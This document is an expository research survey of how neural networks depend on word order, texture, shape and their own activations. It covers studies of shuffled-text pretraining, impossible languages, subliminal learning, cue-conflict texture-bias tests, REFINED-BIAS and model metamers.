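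They also trained probes, which are small separate models, to predict grammatical structure from a language model's internal values. On one dataset, one probe found 80% of the grammatical links between words using the ordinary model's values and 69% using the shuffled one's. It found 74% using the values of the model pretrained on independently drawn words, which had no sentences to learn grammar from, so a good part of the score must come from the probe's own training.

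Ravishankar and colleagues reported that simple classifiers could often identify, from the shuffled model's internal values, which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. The classifiers were right 65% to 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for the ordinary model and little more than 50% for the model without position information. The shuffled model receives position as an input, so this shows that it retains that information, but not that it uses it.

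A model could still learn about word order from shuffled text, which matters to anyone designing such a test. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in the right order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Some original word pairs also survive by chance. In a uniformly random shuffle of $n$ different words, a given adjacent pair stays together in order with probability $1/n$, so a five-word sentence keeps a fifth of its pairs on average and a 25-word sentence keeps 4%. Ravishankar and colleagues found faint traces of order even after shuffling the pieces themselves, because short sentences tend to contain different words from long ones.

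The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Word co-occurrence is enough to learn much of what these tasks require, but some tasks require more. Neither result shows that a RoBERTa pretrained on ordinary text ignores word order, because the RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled text is a different model.

Co-occurrence isn't always enough to make pretraining useful either. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) pretrained models on artificial sequences generated by five kinds of simple procedure, then trained them to predict a property of molecules. Shuffling the tokens within each artificial sequence removed the benefit of pretraining for all five kinds.

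### Larger models and unnatural orders

Kallini and colleagues tested a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn real languages no more easily than languages no human could learn. They trained GPT-2, a small model that predicts the next token, on English in various orders and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was highest when each sentence was shuffled in its own random order, and next highest when all sentences of the same length were shuffled the same way, so the claim did not hold for this model.

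*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) added eight more languages and concluded the opposite, that the models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each rearranged language than on ordinary English, for models trained on that language.

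| Order | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token first | +30% | +15% | +10% |
| Fixed for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +17% |
| New random order each time | +84% | +92% | +39% |

A fixed order is reversible, so the text as a whole is exactly as predictable as before, and an ideal model would show no increase. GPT-2's 58% increase therefore measures what it failed to learn. A random order adds uncertainty that no model can remove. Five different tokens can come in 120 orders, so even a model given the five tokens would need 6.9 bits to predict their order. Jia and colleagues argue that the gap persists in large models because random shuffling destroys part of the meaning, but the added randomness would preserve the gap even if no meaning were lost.

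They attribute the narrowing gap for fixed orders to scale. The larger models had also been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before any rearranged English, which may have helped narrow the gap. Among the Qwen models, the increase for the fixed order stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. Scale alone seems to explain less of the narrowing than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests.

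Complete reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1% and did not raise Llama's at all. A reversed sentence is as unnatural as a scrambled one, but words that were adjacent stay adjacent. Language models, like convolutional networks, learn more easily from data in which related items are close together.

### Shuffled input to trained models

Testing a trained model on shuffled input comes closer to measuring reliance. *The Language of Looking* (2026), a study of eye movements, expresses the result as

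$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{real}}},$$

where PPL is perplexity. Its model learned from sequences in their real order. A model that used only the frequencies of single tokens would score zero, since shuffling doesn't change those.

If shuffling has little effect on a capable language model, the result is ambiguous because the model may be able to work out the original order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2 could predict the next word without knowing the order of the words before it. When the researchers put those words in a random order, predictions soon became much worse, because the most recent words, which are the most informative, often ended up far from the word being predicted. When they inferred a likely order first, predictions were only slightly worse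 than with the original order. A model that restores the order in this way still depends on order, even though shuffling barely affects its score.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether language models can restore the order of 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, scrambled in all 23 possible ways. Twelve models in use in late 2025 answered correctly between 12% and 31% of the time when they had to reply at once, compared with about 4% for guessing one of the other 23 orders. Written reasoning helped some models a great deal, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. The models often explained what an expression meant while getting its order wrong, so they could evidently recognise it from its characters alone.

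Shuffling also changes how a model represents a sentence internally. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely two models agree on which sentences are similar. The alignment score was 0.47 when both models read intact sentences, 0.44 when one read paraphrases, and 0.22 when one read the same words scrambled. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but its effect grew through the middle of the network. The early layers apparently represent mainly which words are present, while later layers also represent how the words combine.

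*The Order Effect* (2025) found that language models almost always become less accurate when the parts of their input are reordered, even when those parts are only the answer options of a multiple-choice question. The options mean the same in any order, so a fall in accuracy shows that the models rely on an order that is irrelevant to the task.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, a language model picks up a trait by training on another model's output, even though that output seems unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers fine-tune a "teacher" model to favour dogs and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists then tends to favour dogs too. Training the student on shuffled or resampled lists can show whether this effect depends on the order of the numbers or on how often each one occurs.

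Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that earlier work by Cloud and colleagues and by Schrodi and colleagues largely removed the effect in chat models by altering number lists in related ways. For their own experiment, Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then replaced every number in another model's lists with an independent draw from those frequencies. But in three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, the resampled lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect. In one version, students gave "dog" a probability of 73% after training on the teacher's real lists, 46% after the resampled lists and 1% after lists from a model without the preference.

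The effect depended on the particular numbers. When Tang and colleagues assigned the same frequencies to different numbers with just as many digits, the effect nearly vanished in five of six comparisons. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, resampled lists kept only 5% to 36% of the effect.

The high figures for Pythia are weak evidence about order, because the teachers' real lists averaged just 1.0 to 1.2 numbers. Lists that short have hardly any order to lose, so resampling mainly broke the link between each number and the prompt that produced it. When Tang and colleagues used teachers that wrote longer lists, the resampled versions kept only 11% of the effect for the fully trained Pythia. This fits the earlier results better, although resampled versions of longer lists also kept less of the effect at other stages of training, and the cause isn't clear.

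### Captions and forecasts

A model that ignores order treats a text as a "bag of words", so it can't distinguish "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) makes this criticism of models that match images with captions. One test gives such a model an image, its real caption and four shuffled versions. If the model ignores order, all five captions get the same score and it picks the real one 20% of the time. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because the shuffled captions are usually ungrammatical and a model could reject them without using the image. Swapping the words "dog" and "cat" avoids this problem because both captions are grammatical.

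*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) narrows the criticism. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them. According to this reply, it behaves like a bag of words only when it compares a caption with an image, not within text or images alone. If so, the lists contain the missing information, but CLIP matches them poorly.

In forecasting, insensitivity to order is a warning sign. Zeng and colleagues (2022) shuffled the past values that transformers received as input and found that, for exchange rates, the transformers' errors hardly changed, while those of a simple linear model rose sharply. If the past values are 10, 11, 12 and 13, a rule that continues the last step predicts 14. If they are shuffled to 13, 10, 12 and 11, it predicts 10. A rule that predicts the average gives 11.5 both times because it doesn't use the trend.

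With several channels, the result also depends on whether they all get the same shuffle, just as the result of phase randomisation depends on whether they share the same random angles. Ostadsharif Memar and Dehghani's model of brain recordings never uses the order of events, so shuffling every channel the same way would not change its accuracy.

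## Do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

Image classifiers use both texture and shape, and which seems to matter more depends heavily on the test. A photograph of a cat shows an outline and a pattern of fur, and a network could learn to recognise cats from either. A network that used only the fur would resemble a bag-of-words model. A well-known 2018 study concluded that standard networks go mostly by texture. Later studies using other images and scores found that the same kind of network depends mainly on small shapes, or responds to both cues about equally.

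### Making an image with the same texture

A texture such as gravel or fur has the same statistics everywhere. In 1962 the vision researcher Béla Julesz proposed that these statistics determine which textures people can tell apart. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, give a later version of the hypothesis. It assumes a list of measurements $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ such that two textures $P$ and $Q$ look the same to people exactly when

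$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\phi_k(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi_k(x)] \quad\text{for every } k.$$

These constraints have the same form as those in the maximum-entropy formula. The hard part is finding the right list.

Portilla and Simoncelli chose their texture statistics by hand in 2000. Their program passes an image through a bank of filters, each of which responds to detail of one size and orientation. It then computes summary statistics, such as how strongly the responses of different filters vary together, and adjusts a noise image until its statistics match those of the original. This works well for many textures but not all.

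Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the filters with VGG-19, a convolutional network that had learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Each layer of such a network contains many features, and each feature produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position. Gatys and colleagues summarised the maps of a layer in a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of features:

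$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$.

Suppose a layer has two features, one for dark spots and one for yellow fur, and the image has four positions. The spot feature responds with 2, 0, 1, 0 and the fur feature with 1, 0, 3, 0. The entries of the Gram matrix are then $G_{11} = 4+1 = 5$, $G_{22} = 1+9 = 10$ and $G_{12} = 2+3 = 5$. If we reverse the order of the positions, the responses become 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 0, 1, and all three sums stay the same. If we instead shift only the fur responses one place to the right, they become 0, 1, 0, 3 and $G_{12}$ drops to zero. The Gram matrix therefore records that the spots are on the fur, but not where the spotted fur is.

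To make a new texture, the program stores the original image's Gram matrices for several layers and starts from random noise. It repeatedly makes small changes to every pixel to reduce the squared differences between the noise's Gram matrices and the stored ones, until the two sets nearly agree. With only the first layer, the result looks much like noise with the original's power spectrum. Features in higher layers respond to larger areas, so adding those layers preserves larger pieces of the original, and a photograph of an object becomes a jumble of recognisable fragments.

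These images are less random than a surrogate should ideally be. The full model matches about 852,000 numbers, more than five times the number of pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph, and no step maximises entropy. Gatys and colleagues got similar quality with about 10,000 numbers, which means that much of the full set is redundant. The synthetic images also keep some information about position. One original image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box appeared in the same corner of the synthetic versions. Gatys and colleagues attribute this to features that respond only along the borders of the image.

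What counts as texture in this method depends on the network used to measure it. When Gatys and colleagues gave VGG-19 random weights, the synthesis failed, and an older trained network gave poorer textures. The matched statistics also don't correspond closely to what people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used a program to group 5,640 images by the similarity of their Gram matrices. People had already sorted these images into 47 categories such as "striped" and "bumpy". Identifying an image's category takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the groups supplied at most about 2.7 bits for any of the 12 networks tested. A classifier trained on the category labels might extract more, but images with similar Gram matrices evidently often look different to people.

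### Early evidence for texture

The first results suggested that texture provides much of the information needed to classify an image. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs. The right class was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that classify each small square of a photograph separately and average the scores, so they cannot use how the squares are arranged. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among the top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With squares of 17 × 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. For the tench, a large fish, the most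 informative squares often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding up their catch.

Both results show that local patterns contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet, but they don't show what information an ordinary network uses. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested an ordinary network, VGG-16, on "texturised" photographs made by the method of Gatys and colleagues. Its accuracy was 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the texturised versions, many of which people found very hard to recognise.

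That comparison favours the network. The program adjusted the images until they produced the right feature statistics in a VGG network, so it is not surprising that a VGG network still recognised them. (The next section covers the extreme case, where images match every activation in a layer.) Brendel and Bethge also note that the synthesis method doesn't work with ResNets, for reasons nobody fully understood.

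Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) got a very different result with another set of texture-only images. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, they made a texture version of every ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50 classified only 9.3% of the texture test images correctly, compared with about 76% of ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 0.1%.

Ge and colleagues made their images without a neural network. Their program cut two patches from each photograph, one from the centre and one from a random place, usually 96 × 96 pixels each. It then built a new image one pixel at a time, copying from the patches a pixel whose surroundings resembled the pixels already in place nearby. Two patches of that size cover at most 37% of a 224 × 224 photograph, so they may miss an animal's head or feet entirely, whereas Gram matrices summarise the whole photograph.

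The scoring differs as well. Brendel and Bethge don't say how they counted correct answers, but 90.1% is typical of VGG-16 when an answer counts as correct if any of the top five guesses is right, and is much too high for the first guess alone. The 9.3% almost certainly counts only first guesses. The choice of network probably matters less, since 9.3% was among the higher scores of the networks Ge and colleagues tested.

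Accuracy also varied widely between classes around the 9.3% average. ResNet-50 was right less than 2.5% of the time for 343 classes and more than half the time for 15, including rapeseed and window screens, which hardly anyone would try to recognise by their outline.

### Cat shape, elephant skin

Texture-only images can show what a network is able to recognise, but not whether it follows texture or shape when an image contains both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) therefore tested networks on images in which texture and shape conflict. They had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people, but these images look so different from the training photographs that the low scores could be due to distribution shift alone.

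Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A program changes a photograph of a cat until its Gram matrices match those of a close-up of elephant skin, while keeping the higher-layer features that represent the cat's layout roughly the same. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified every original photograph correctly.

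People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers translated the networks' answers into the same categories. Only answers that named one of the two classes in the image counted:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}.$$

By this measure, people chose the shape in 95.9% of decided cases. ResNet-50 chose the texture in 77.9%, VGG-16 in 82.8% and AlexNet in 57.1%.

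Geirhos and colleagues also showed that training can change a network's preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of decided cases, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The architecture was the same, so the original preference must have come largely from the data. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached 70% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% when trained and tested on the repainted version. The repainting had evidently removed most of the useful local patterns.

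The difference between people and networks may be partly due to the images. Geirhos and colleagues mention that many were hard for both people and networks to recognise. When they told a second group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, that group still gave mostly shape answers, so people may have chosen shape because they couldn't make out the texture. Burgert and colleagues add that the answer icons were silhouettes, which could have led unsure participants to choose shape. They also point out that the texture fills the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from all positions therefore gets more evidence for the texture class.

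Geirhos and colleagues tried one other kind of conflict between shape and texture, in which they cut an object's silhouette out of a sheet of texture and placed it on white. The same networks showed a weaker texture bias on these images. The researchers thought these images were harder to interpret, but both kinds are legitimate ways of combining a shape with a texture.

### Removing one cue at a time

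Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They showed people and networks 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each kept. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. This smooths out fur and gravel but leaves strong edges sharp. They disturbed shape with the patch shuffling described earlier.

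| Share of original accuracy kept | People | ResNet-50, basic training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Patches shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | 97% | 83% | 96% |
| Patches shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | 76% | 28% | 76% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 98% |

Fine shuffling hurt ResNet-50's performance far more than smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture. CLIP came closest to people. The ResNet-50 result depends a little on how one counts answers. The researchers accepted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above one half. When they counted its best guess instead, ResNet-50 kept 84% with smoothed texture and 36% with the 6 × 6 grid.

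The comparison is unfair because the two alterations remove very different amounts of their cues. Burgert and colleagues measured fine detail and edges, as proxies for texture and shape, before and after each alteration. By their measure, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended on texture might well manage with half of it. A Gaussian blur leaves only 35% of the texture, but it also removes a third of the measured shape.

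Even the 18% is hard to interpret. The shape measure compares edges at the same positions in both images, so moving a patch counts as destroying every edge in it, even though the patch may still contain an intact ear. The texture measure understates the change, because it can't exceed 100% and so misses the extra fine detail added by the seams between patches.

The seams alone lower the score considerably. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54 with the lines alone and to 0.07 with the patches shuffled, so the lines were enough to cause about half the loss. The rest presumably comes from breaking up the picture, as Burgert and colleagues say. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so the control may slightly overstate the effect of the seams. The seams matter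 much less for ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, which scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with the shuffle.

The choice of photographs also made the loss from smoothing look small. For most categories, Burgert and colleagues picked the images that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. Over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% with smoothed texture and 24% with the 6 × 6 shuffle. Smoothing still reduced accuracy less than shuffling did, and this held in 88% of the classes, but a loss of more than a third is little evidence that a network can do without texture.

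One reason for the larger loss may be that many ImageNet classes are hard to tell apart by shape. Ge and colleagues trained networks to treat a photograph and a jumble of patches from it as different, which made them follow shape more often in cue-conflict images. When this training was applied strongly, accuracy at naming dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. Accuracy at recognising that the animal was a dog hardly changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%, so a test with 16 broad categories would not detect this use of texture.

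### Is a small shape a texture?

The studies of BagNets and of shuffled patches are compatible, even though the first found that small squares of a photograph are enough to classify it and the second found that ResNet-50 does poorly when a photograph is cut into a 6 × 6 grid and rearranged. The patches in that grid are only about 37 pixels wide, so a 33 × 33 square fits inside each one in just 25 positions. That makes 900 positions across all the patches, out of 36,864 in the whole image. The shuffle therefore cuts through about 98% of the squares that a BagNet of this size would use. We would expect ResNet-50's poor result if it relied on patterns about 30 pixels wide.

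Burgert and colleagues call such patterns local shape, while Geirhos and colleagues count the success of BagNets as evidence for texture. The Geirhos definition allows a texture to contain small shapes as long as these repeat across the image, as in a "bottle texture", which is a photograph of many bottles side by side. So the disagreement is partly about terminology, and both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises medium-sized fragments and makes less use of how they are arranged.

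ResNet-50 differs from a large BagNet, though, in how it combines information across an image. Brendel and Bethge masked separate parts of a photograph, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, if the parts are far enough apart, masking them together changes the evidence for a class by the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true of deeper and more accurate networks, so they must combine information over longer distances.

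### Medical and satellite images

The balance also depends on what a network is trained to recognise. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks' performance generally dropped most with the loss of colour, which is often diagnostic in stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood cells and very little for skin and retinas.

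For aerial and satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy substantially in all five collections, and shuffling patches reduced it less than it did for everyday photographs. This might be expected, since farmland and housing estates have a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline. Networks first trained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape in satellite images, and less on texture and colour, than networks without that training.

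Unequal doses are less of a problem in these comparisons, because all the networks had the same architecture and were tested on images altered in the same ways. The same filter may still remove more useful information from an image of a ploughed field than from one of a teapot. But that is also a difference between the domains, and it helps explain why no single answer could hold for all image classifiers.

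### Preference and sensitivity

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize cue-conflict tests on three grounds and propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS.

Their first criticism is that style transfer doesn't separate the two cues cleanly or keep them in balance. For example, a keyboard with elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard, and some of the "textures" contain visible outlines. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both classes in the images, people got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. This supports the suspicion that people almost always chose shape partly because they didn't recognise the textures.

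The second is that a ratio does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it responds to both cues ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise when it gets no better at shapes, because it has become worse at textures.

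The third criticism is that the test only counts answers from a permitted list. If a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", but "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". The network then gets credit for recognising a cue that it mistook for something else.

REFINED-BIAS has 6,000 images, 300 in each of 20 classes, and no image contains competing shape and texture cues. Ten classes, such as hourglasses and clocks, have a distinctive shape, and their images show only white contours on black. The other ten, such as strawberries and cheetahs, have a distinctive texture, and their images consist of rearranged patches from the interior of the object.

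The score uses the rank of the right class among all the network's possible answers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

If the right class comes first for one image, second for another and fourth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because the second and third images would count as entirely wrong. Kim and colleagues calculate one sensitivity for shape and one for texture. A network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

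The new images are much easier to recognise than the cue-conflict images. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the right class for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. On the cue-conflict images, with all answers allowed, they named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither cue, and the usual ratio excludes them.

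ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which means almost no preference for either texture or shape. Its sensitivities in the paper's appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.

The two sensitivities are more informative than their ratio. BagNets can't detect large shapes, and the one limited to 9 × 9 pixels had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72, so the contour images seem to require larger structures. The version with 33 × 33 pixels reached 0.24 for shape, less than half of ResNet-50's score, and 0.80 for texture, well above ResNet-50's. A ResNet-50 trained with one of the newer recipes improved on the basic version in both, with 0.83 for shape and 0.67 for texture. Its preference on the cue-conflict images was almost the same as the basic version's, and the ratio did not reflect the improvement.

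### How much depends on the chosen classes

A preference near one half doesn't mean that ResNet-50 gives shape and texture equal weight in an ordinary photograph. The two scores come from different classes, with shape measured on hourglasses and clocks and texture on strawberries and cheetahs. If Kim and colleagues had picked harder textures, the texture sensitivity would have dropped and the same network would have seemed to prefer shape. They tried to make the two sets comparable, and people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, but sets that are comparable for people may not be comparable for a network.

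A high score on this test, as on any surrogates, also doesn't show what a network relies on in ordinary photographs. A network that can recognise a clock from its contours might still use something else to recognise one in a photograph.

The choice of classes has a large effect on the results. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in ways that they expected to strengthen reliance on shape, such as on repainted images. All four groups of these networks shifted significantly towards shape when tested with the chosen classes, but none did with classes that have no distinctive shape or texture. Kim and colleagues expected no shift in a fifth group, trained to resist tiny malicious changes to the pixels, but found one. They take the effect of class choice as a reason to use distinctive classes. This effect also means that their conclusions may not extend to the many ImageNet classes that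 people recognise by a mixture of cues.

The case for the new test rests largely on these expectations. REFINED-BIAS matched all five, but the cue-conflict test and a version of Burgert and colleagues' method did not. However, nobody has independently established how much each kind of training changes a network's use of shape. Training against malicious changes could make a network follow shape more closely, as it appears to on the cue-conflict images. A better check would use networks whose dependence is already known, such as BagNets, which rely on small patterns.

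### What changes the answer

Allowing all 1,000 ImageNet classes as answers raises ResNet-50's texture preference on the cue-conflict images only from 78% to a little over 80%, so for this network the restricted list of answers explains almost none of the difference between the old test and the new one. Most of the difference must come from the images and from replacing a forced choice with two separate scores. REFINED-BIAS changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Running the rank-based score on the cue-conflict images, and reporting shape and texture separately, would help separate the two effects.

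The definition of texture determines whether a pattern 30 pixels wide counts as texture or shape, but it doesn't alter any measurement. Reporting the size of the patterns would avoid the problem. Described that way, the results for a ResNet-50 with basic training are fairly consistent. The network depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels across, loses some accuracy without fine surface detail, and can recognise many objects from their contours alone. When shape and texture conflict, it usually follows the texture, at least if the texture fills the picture.

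Even this description is less accurate for networks trained with newer methods. The ResNet-50s trained with modern recipes tolerate shuffled patches better and recognise isolated contours more often. Among larger models, Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and found a significant preference for shape in all three, while the cue-conflict images revealed it in only one. "Texture-biased" fairly summarises how certain networks from the 2010s responded to one set of images, but it describes image classifiers in general poorly.

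## What if the matched statistics are the model's own activations?

The tests so far check whether a model uses a statistic a researcher has chosen, such as a covariance or a word-pair frequency. Researchers can instead record the model's internal responses to one input (its activations), construct a different input that produces the same activations, called a model metamer, and compare the two inputs. The differences between them don't affect these activations, so metamers show what a model ignores, while surrogate tests look for what it relies on.

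The idea comes from research on human vision. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) gives colour as the classic example. Lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, which helped researchers discover that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor.

### What a linear layer ignores

Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$ from three pixels, with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

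For the reference input (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the outputs are 0.7 and 0.9. The null space of $W$, the set of input changes that leave the outputs the same, consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1). Adding 0.2 times this vector to the reference input gives the metamer (0.4, 0.3, 0.6), which has the same outputs.

All three pixels differ between the reference and the metamer, even though the layer responds to each one. The layer discards only the value of $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$, which is 0.1 in the reference and 0.7 in the metamer.

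To find a metamer by gradient descent, we start from another input, say (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), and repeatedly change it to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the reference's. The gradient is $2W^\top W(x - x_{\text{ref}})$, which has no component in the null space. The combination $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ therefore keeps its starting value of 0.7, and the descent ends at (0.4, 0.3, 0.6). For a linear layer, a metamer found this way matches the reference in the part that affects the layer's output and keeps the rest of the starting input, which is noise if we started from noise.

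Real networks are nonlinear, but near any input we can replace $W$ with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input value. If the input has $d$ values and the Jacobian has rank $r$, a tiny change in any of $d - r$ independent directions has almost no effect on the output, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a final layer with 1,000 class scores leaves at least 149,528 such directions. ReLU units in the hidden layers add more, because they output zero for any negative value. Later layers can't recover what an earlier one has discarded, so these invariances accumulate through the network.

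### Metamers of deep layers

The main experiments are those of Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their program works as follows:

1. Run the reference photograph through the network and store the response $A$ of every unit at one stage. Unlike a Gram matrix, this keeps the responses at each position separate.
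2. Start from a grey image with faint random noise.
3. Run this image through the network and compare its responses $A'$ with the stored ones, using $\lVert A - A'\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$ as the loss.
4. Keep the network's weights fixed and change the pixels slightly to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat 24,000 times, halving the maximum step size every 3,000 steps.

The match is never perfect, so a metamer had to pass two checks to be kept. The network's responses to the metamer and the reference image had to be far more similar than its responses to randomly paired training examples, and it had to give the metamer and the reference the same label.

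They tested ten vision networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. From 400 photographs in 16 categories, they made metamers for several stages of each network. About 20 people took part in each experiment. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory test of the same kind, people had recognised 89% of ordinary photographs.

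Metamers of early stages still resembled the photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers at each later stage, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks still gave these images the original label. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. Two hearing networks gave similar results. Listeners tried to identify which of 793 words occurred in the middle of a two-second recording, and late-stage metamers sounded like noise to them.

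Feather and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Networks that had learned without class labels also had unrecognisable late metamers. Networks trained on the repainted photographs that make classifiers follow shape more often had them too, so a preference for texture isn't the cause. How closely a metamer matched didn't predict recognition either.

### Why other networks fail to recognise them

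Much of what a network ignores seems to be peculiar to that network. If the task required these invariances, other networks trained on it should share them. But when Feather and colleagues tested networks on each other's metamers, the other networks generally failed to recognise those from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of different vision networks, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks to recognise.

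Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise. This method repeatedly finds small changes to the training images that fool the network, and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Even with adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less often than ordinary photographs.

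Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't seem to explain why people recognise some networks' metamers better than others'. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognition was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were equally resistant. One smoothed its responses before reducing their resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often.

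### Matching several models at once

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such peculiarities by matching three or four networks with a single image. Their program takes ten steps to match one network, moves on to the next, and cycles through the group 4,000 times. For groups of convolutional networks, other networks recognised a reported average of 42% of the metamers made from layers 80% of the way through, whereas most earlier attempts had stayed below 20%. Groups of standard transformers did poorly. Transformers with adversarial training produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise.

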